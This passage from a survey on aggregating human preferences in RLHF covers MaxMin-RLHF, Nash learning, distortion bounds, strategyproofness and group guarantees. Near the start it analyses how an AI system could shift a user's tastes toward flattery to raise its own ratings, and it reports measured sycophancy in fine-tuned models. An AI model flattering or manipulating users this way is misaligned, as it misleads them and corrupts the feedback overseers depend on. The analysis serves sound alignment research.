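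Tastes may also drift over the years. In *PRISM-X*, 92.0% of returning participants agreed that the statement they had written in 2023 still reflected their preferences, even though the share who used language models every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. But 46.8% edited the statement when given the chance, usually only slightly, and showing people their old words encourages them to agree, much as Wu's participants accepted choices they had not made. The strong performance of models trained on two-year-old ratings is better evidence of stability. However, pooled ratings did nearly as well as personal ones, so this evidence is mostly about tastes that people share.

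A developer can handle slow drift in what people want by collecting new labels and giving old ones less weight. Changes caused by the AI system itself are much harder to handle. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models them by replacing the single reward function of reinforcement learning with a family $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. The parameter $\theta$ is the person's current tastes, which may depend on what the system has done so far. The same action with the same result can then be good under one $\theta$ and bad under another.

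Suppose a writer values frank criticism at 2 a week and flattery at 1, but after one week of flattery would value flattery at 4 and criticism at 0. Ten weeks of frank criticism is worth 20. Ten weeks of flattery is worth 37 if we judge each week by the writer's tastes at the time (1 for the first week and 36 for the next nine), but only 10 if we judge by their original tastes. A system that maximises satisfaction by the writer's tastes at the time will flatter them, and every label it collects after the first week will show that they prefer flattery.

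*PRISM-X* reports early signs of this. An AI grader scored the fine-tuned models half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale than the models without this training, and participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations. When either the model or the participant was more sycophantic in one turn, the other tended to be slightly more so in the next. The effects were small and cover only a few minutes of conversation, so they do not show a lasting change in anyone's tastes.

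Judging everything by a person's original tastes would protect the writer, but it would also block changes that most people welcome. A beginner might value finished code at 2 and explanations at 1, but after a week of reading explanations, value finished code at 0 and explanations at 4. These numbers are identical to the writer's, so no rule that uses only the rewards can encourage the beginner's change and prevent the writer's. The 2024 paper compares eight definitions of serving a person whose tastes can change, and each either fails to rule out undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

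## Turning differing rewards into one policy

A developer who has estimated a separate reward for each group of labellers may still want a single policy, perhaps because they don't know who is asking or because they think an answer about safety should not depend on who is asking. When groups want different answers, one policy can't give every group its favourite, so the developer needs a rule for weighing their rewards against each other. Using the standard method also means choosing a rule. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, write that loss functions "act as implicit aggregation rules", and the rule implicit in the standard loss is Borda count.

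### Three rules and three answers

Suppose patients ask a chatbot what a scan result means. It can write a plain summary, a full account with survival statistics, or a gentle reply that mostly suggests calling the doctor. The numbers below are hypothetical, and for now we assume all three groups' rewards are on the same scale.

| | Plain | Full | Gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward to the 60% who want the main point | 5 | 4 | 3 |
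| Reward to the 30% who want every detail | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Reward to the 10% whom statistics distress | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Average reward | 4.1 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Reward to the worst-off group | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Rivals it beats head to head | both | gentle | neither |

If we ignore the penalty for drifting from the starting model, each rule picks a different response.

The full account has the highest average reward. Choosing by average reward requires knowing how strongly people feel. If the 30% valued the full account at 5 instead of 10, they would still prefer it, but the plain summary would have the highest average.

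Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose maximising the reward of the worst-off group:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $r_u$ is the reward of group $u$. This favours the gentle reply, which is worth 3 to everyone, although it has the lowest average and loses to both rivals. The size of the distressed group makes no difference, so the rule would choose the same reply if only 0.1% of patients were in it. The way the developer divides people into groups does make a difference. If a fit with two types put the distressed patients together with the 60%, the same rule would write the plain summary 81% of the time, the full account 19% of the time, and the gentle reply never.

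Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look for the policy that no rival beats:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a random person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. With logistic noise, the plain summary beats the full account 53% of the time and the gentle reply 71% of the time, so this policy always writes the plain summary. The standard fit also ranks the plain summary first, but only narrowly, with a Borda count of 0.577 against 0.572 for the full account.

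Sometimes every response loses to some other response. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one third of people prefer B to A, another third prefer A to C, and the rest prefer C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs and splits evenly on them, so B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each by two to one. The policy that no rival beats then produces each response a third of the time. This policy barely changes if the first group is slightly smaller or larger than the others, but a policy that only maximises the fitted reward always produces A in the first case and B in the second.

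The contrast is weaker in practice, because the fitted rewards in this example are almost equal and the drift penalty keeps the policy from changing abruptly. If the first group's share is two percentage points below a third, standard RLHF at $\beta=0.1$ would write A only about 1.5 times as often as B.

### Tests of the worst-off rule and Nash learning

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested their rule on film reviews written by GPT-2. In the simulated labels, 80% of people preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while their rule produced reviews that were both positive and short. Each group was indifferent to what the other wanted, so there was little conflict between them. The test shows that training on a single reward can leave a minority's preference unmet even when meeting it would make the majority almost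 no worse off.

They then used a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating labellers from two groups. A single reward model predicted the minority's choices with 70.4% accuracy when the groups were equal in size, but with 42.0% accuracy when the majority was ten times as large as the minority. This is strong evidence that the mix of labellers matters when their tastes differ this much.

The evidence for the remedy is weaker. On one of three datasets, the model trained with the worst-off rule beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A model trained with a single reward won 55.1% and 45.1% when the groups were in a ratio of ten to one. But the worst-off result appears to come from evenly split groups, and with an even split the single-reward model won 56.0% and 52.0%. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a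 standard error of about 7 percentage points, and GPT-4 was both the labeller and the judge.

Nash learning replaces the reward model with a network that takes two responses and predicts how many people prefer each. During training, the policy's response is compared with one from a mixture of the current policy and the starting model, and the reward is the predicted chance that the policy's response is preferred. The network doesn't need the Bradley–Terry formula. With enough data, its prediction for a pair doesn't depend on which other pairs are in the dataset, so the method avoids a major weakness of Borda count.

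In a summarisation test, a large language model chose summaries from the best version of Nash learning over those from an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that this does not establish which method is better, because they used different learned models for the two and did not tune the settings carefully. The test also did not measure how well either method served different groups of people.

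Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object that Nash learning considers only average win rates. A response that half of people love and half hate can have the same win rate as one that everybody finds acceptable. They replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, and report better safety results with no significant loss in overall win rate. Their main analysis applies this measure to the rival responses a policy might face. To protect a minority, a developer would have to apply it to the people choosing between responses, which their framework also allows.

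### Which rules comparisons can support

Shirali and colleagues argue that comparisons rule out the worst-off rule and leave only weighted averages. Choices reveal only differences in reward, so adding 5 to all three of the distressed patients' rewards, making them 7, 5 and 8, changes none of their choices. Each response's average reward rises by 0.5, so the order of the averages stays the same. But the distressed patients are no longer the worst off, so under the worst-off rule the same data now lead to a different policy, which produces the plain summary 75% of the time and the full account 25%.

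The general proof considers a function $f$ that combines the groups' rewards for one response into a single score. Since the level of each group's rewards is unknown, adding any constant to any group's rewards must leave the ranking of responses unchanged. If the rewards can vary freely and $f$ is reasonably smooth, the difference between two scores then depends only on the differences in the groups' rewards, so $f$ must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

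A developer can still use the worst-off rule by getting the missing levels from another source. They could ask people whether each response is acceptable, provided that everyone means the same thing by "acceptable". They could also measure each group's gain over a baseline, such as the starting model's usual answer, so that any unknown constant cancels. Shirali and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this second version, because the score of one response depends on the reward of another.

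The choice of baseline can decide the result, though. In the scan example, the rule keeps whichever response is the baseline, because every change makes at least one group worse off. A developer could instead measure how far each group falls short of its own favourite and minimise the largest shortfall. The policy would then write the full account 70% of the time and the gentle reply 30%. All of these rules protect the worst-off group in some sense, and a developer cannot tell from the comparisons which sense is right.

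The case for averages also needs an assumption about scale, because people who consistently choose one answer may prefer it strongly or may just choose more reliably. If the 30% who want every detail choose three times as reliably as everyone else, their true rewards could be 1, 3.3 and 1, a third of those in the table. The plain summary would then average 3.5 and the full account 3.4, reversing their order. Shirali and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everyone follows the same choice rule.

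A weighted average can still favour a disadvantaged group. If the other two groups share the remaining weight two to one, the gentle reply comes first once the distressed patients have more than 57% of the weight. *MPO* (2025) shows that the worst-off rule is itself a weighted average, with weights that make the objective as low as possible. Those weights depend on the levels that comparisons do not determine. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of rule is ultimately a social and policy question, so it also depends on who has the authority to decide.

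### How much average reward a method can lose

Even a developer who settles on average reward can't generally recover it from anonymous choices. Gölz and colleagues measure how much a method can lose. They assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the same rationality coefficient, or sharpness, $\beta$. The distortion of a method is the worst-case value of

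$$\frac{\text{best achievable average reward}}{\text{average reward the method attains}}$$

with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 guarantees only half of the best average. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

Nash learning achieves exactly this bound. Without a limit on drifting from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most $D(\beta)^2$, and is always worse than Nash learning's when there are three or more responses.

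| Sharpness, β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee, which Nash learning achieves | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

At a sharpness of 1, a method can guarantee at most 92% of the best average reward. At 5, the figure falls to 39%.

The loss occurs because the logistic curve flattens at large gaps. Suppose the sharpness is 5 and about 2.5% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. Everyone else values A at 0 and the others at 0.01. The first group almost always chooses A, and the second chooses against it only slightly more often than not. These effects cancel, so every pair of responses splits 50/50 and no method can identify A from these comparisons. But A's average reward is 0.0247, which is 2.53 times the average of 0.0098 for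 each other response.

The proof for Nash learning uses the same curve. Over the possible range of rewards, the chance of winning a comparison stays below a line whose slopes are known:

$$P(A\succ B)-\tfrac12\ \le\ \beta\left(\tfrac14\,\bar u_A-\ell\,\bar u_B\right),\qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}$$

Here $\bar u_A$ and $\bar u_B$ are the average rewards of the two responses. The same inequality holds for policies. Since no rival beats the Nash policy, it wins at least half its comparisons with the policy that has the best average reward. The left side is then zero or more, so the best average is at most $\frac{1}{4\ell} = D(\beta)$ times the Nash policy's average.

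These are worst cases, and a typical population could lose much less. Dividing the rewards in the scan example by 10 puts them between 0 and 1 with a sharpness of 10. At that sharpness, Nash learning guarantees a ratio of at most 5.00, and its actual ratio in the example is $5.4/4.1$, or 1.32.

A large ratio also does not always mean a large loss. In the example with the 50/50 splits, the ratio is 2.53, but the best policy gains only 0.015 more than the others on a scale from 0 to 1. If the majority valued the other responses at 0.5 instead of 0.01, and about 46% of people wanted A, every pair would still split evenly. The ratio would fall to 1.72, but the loss would rise to 0.19. The ratio also depends on what counts as zero, which comparisons do not reveal. Adding 1 to every reward in the original example would reduce the ratio to about 1.015 without changing what anyone wants.

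The most serious result for RLHF is that the drift penalty can leave the policy choosing the worse of two responses that labellers rarely compared. Suppose the sharpness is still 5, and nearly every comparison in the dataset involves a popular response C that the starting model almost never writes. Of the labellers, 97% value A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1. The other 3% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C and A wins 3.2%, so the fit gives B a higher reward than A. The penalty keeps the policy from moving to C, so it chooses B over A, although A's average reward is 0.194 and B's is 0.03. Labellers would choose A over B 71% of the time, but the dataset contains almost no direct comparisons between them.

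Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with sharpness, and that certain ways of pairing responses make it unlimited. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in all these cases. A similar loss could occur when a developer trains a small model on comparisons between the answers of much stronger ones. It is an open question how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the starting model itself.

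### What a second label from each person adds

The lower bound for all methods assumes one comparison per person. When each person gives two or more, Gölz and colleagues can extend the bound only to methods that rarely choose a response that loses to every other response. A method might therefore still do better by using the links between one person's answers.

Shirali and colleagues use those links to correct DPO. Let $\Delta$ be a person's reward for A minus their reward for B, and $\bar\Delta$ its average over people. DPO in effect treats A's win rate $p$ as $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$, which ignores how much people differ. A closer approximation adds a term for the variance:

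$$p\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta)\approx\frac{J-p^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}$$

where $J$ is the chance that the same person would choose A twice. The quantity $J-p^2$ is a quarter of the persistent disagreement $\tau$ that repeated questions measure, so the correction disappears when people differ only through noise.

Suppose half of people have a reward gap of 2 in favour of A and the other half are indifferent. The true average gap is 1, and A wins 69% of the time. The standard fit estimates the gap as 0.80, and the corrected formula gives 1.01. The approximation becomes less accurate as people differ more. If half have a gap of 3 and half have a gap of −1, the formula gives a variance of about 3 at the true average, but the real variance is 4.

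The developer can collect two labels from each person on different comparisons, train a network to predict how likely one person is to make both choices, and then give the network the same comparison twice. This way, nobody has to label a comparison more than once. The method takes little extra work if the dataset already records who gave each label, but it relies on the network generalising from pairs of different comparisons to pairs of identical ones.

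Shirali and colleagues tested the correction only in a small simulation with 40 possible responses and three equally common types of people. The average reward was highest near two outlying responses, but DPO favoured the ones in the middle. The corrected version favoured the outlying responses and came closer to the best policy when the researchers made the correction stronger than the theory recommends. This suggests the approximate correction was too weak for the amount of disagreement in the simulation.

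With more information, a developer can recover the average exactly. Suppose there are $K$ equally common types and one person of each type labels every comparison. Shirali and colleagues keep only the comparisons on which all types agree, because under the Bradley–Terry formula

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})}=e^{\Delta_1+\dots+\Delta_K}=e^{K\bar\Delta}$$

Suppose there are two types, with gaps of 3 and −1. Both choose A 25.6% of the time and both choose B 3.5% of the time. The ratio is 7.39 and its logarithm is 2, which divided by the number of types gives the correct average of 1. The method discards the other 71% of comparisons. With ten types who are all nearly indifferent, it would discard 99.8%.

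A better loss function can't avoid this waste. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any direct training loss that always finds the best policy must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. The theorem covers losses that, like DPO's, use the two responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the starting model. This is surprising because the disagreements show how the types' tastes differ.

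Training on unanimous labels modestly outperformed the standard fit in the Llama-3-8B experiments. However, the researchers resampled each comparison's labels until the three types agreed, so they did not measure the loss from discarding comparisons on which the types disagree. As a more practical method, they suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, relabelling the comparisons with the result, and then running DPO. This uses all the data, but the developer must be able to estimate each type's reward, and has to train and store several reward models.

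### When labellers try to sway the result

All of these methods assume that people answer honestly. In the scan example, a policy that maximises average reward writes the full account, but the 60% who prefer the plain summary could change the result by exaggerating their preference. If they chose the plain summary over the full account 98% of the time instead of 73%, the developer would infer a gap of 4 instead of 1. The full account's average would fall from 5.4 to 3.6, and the policy would write the plain summary instead.

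*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who may answer as if they had a reward other than their own. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by doing this. The paper proves that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof, and neither is an earlier method that maximises a cautious estimate of average reward. Under the earlier method, one labeller can reduce the average reward from near its maximum to almost nothing by claiming to care strongly about a feature that no labeller cares about.

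Making a method strategyproof can lower the average reward just as much. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best average reward, which is 2.5% for 40 labellers. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, by which such a rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one person gives a very low average reward when everyone else wants the opposite, and the two fixed options may both be worthless. This too is a worst case, and people with similar tastes would lose much less.

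A compromise called Pessimistic Median of MLEs estimates how much each labeller values each feature of a response, then takes the median of the estimates for each feature. If five people's weights on length are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean and the median are both 3. If the last person pretends to have a weight of 50, the mean rises to 12 but the median stays at 3. To allow for uncertainty, the method chooses the policy with the highest cautious estimate of reward. Under certain conditions, the most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, and the policy's average reward across labellers approaches the best possible as the numbers of labellers and comparisons increase.

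One of those conditions is that the policy can vary each feature independently. Real text often violates it, because a longer answer usually contains more detail. A median also gives no extra weight to strong preferences, whether people report them honestly or not, so the strong preference of the 30% who want every detail would count no more than a weak one.

Random dictatorship is another strategyproof rule, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses it as its main example. For each response, the developer draws a person at random and gives that person's favourite. Lying can't help, because a person's answers matter only when the developer draws that person. In the scan example, the policy would write the plain summary 60% of the time, the full account 30% and the gentle reply 10%. Its average reward is 4.38, higher than Nash learning's. But the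 distressed patients average only 1.5, because they still see the statistics 30% of the time.

### Guarantees for groups

A policy can do well on average across the population and still do badly for one group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* therefore gives a guarantee for every group on a list the developer writes in advance. The groups can overlap, so one person may be both a parent and an older user. The algorithm keeps a separate mix of responses for each group and serves each person a weighted combination of their groups' mixes. After each comparison, it updates the mixes and weights of the groups that include the labeller.

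With enough data, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole, even though each person makes only one comparison. The data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. If the members of a group share a favourite response and the drift limit allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

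The policy needs information about which groups a user belongs to, so that different groups can get different mixes of answers. This can raise the average reward substantially. In the scan example, a chatbot that gave each of the three groups its favourite response would reach an average reward of 6.3, compared with 5.4 for the best single response. The approach does not help a developer who does not know who is asking or who wants to treat everyone alike.

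The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used other people's ratings to measure average reward. Across six overlapping groups, the average distortion of the worst-served group was 1.08 for the new method and 1.28 for Nash learning. Serving the four coffees at random gave a distortion of 1.12, so Nash learning left the worst-served group further from its best option than random serving did. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the data, and the test assumes that everyone's ratings are on the same scale. Still, few other tests in this area use real people's ratings to measure what a policy is worth to them.

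Other work aims for proportional influence instead of high reward. If a developer trains on the majority's favourite response to every prompt, the same 60% of people could decide every response. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) studies rules for a sequence of decisions, under which a group with 30% of the people should get a response it prefers on about 30% of the prompts. This is difficult because people who agree on one prompt may disagree on the next. A ranking also does not show which responses a person would accept, so the paper examines whether one sequence can be proportional for every possible cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable responses in each person's ranking.

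Under the weakest guarantee in the paper, a large enough group gets at least one decision that represents it. Under a stronger one, at least one member gets the group's full share. Neither ensures that the other decisions will be harmless, so in the scan example a proportional policy could still show survival statistics to patients who find them distressing.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) applies a similar idea to choosing a set of $k$ language models that represents a varied population. Its method ensures that any like-minded group making up roughly $1/k$ of the population has a say in the selection. A stronger standard would give larger groups proportionally more of the selected models. But the paper proves that nobody can check whether a set meets one well-known version of that standard, even with complete data on how people choose among every possible set of $k$ models.
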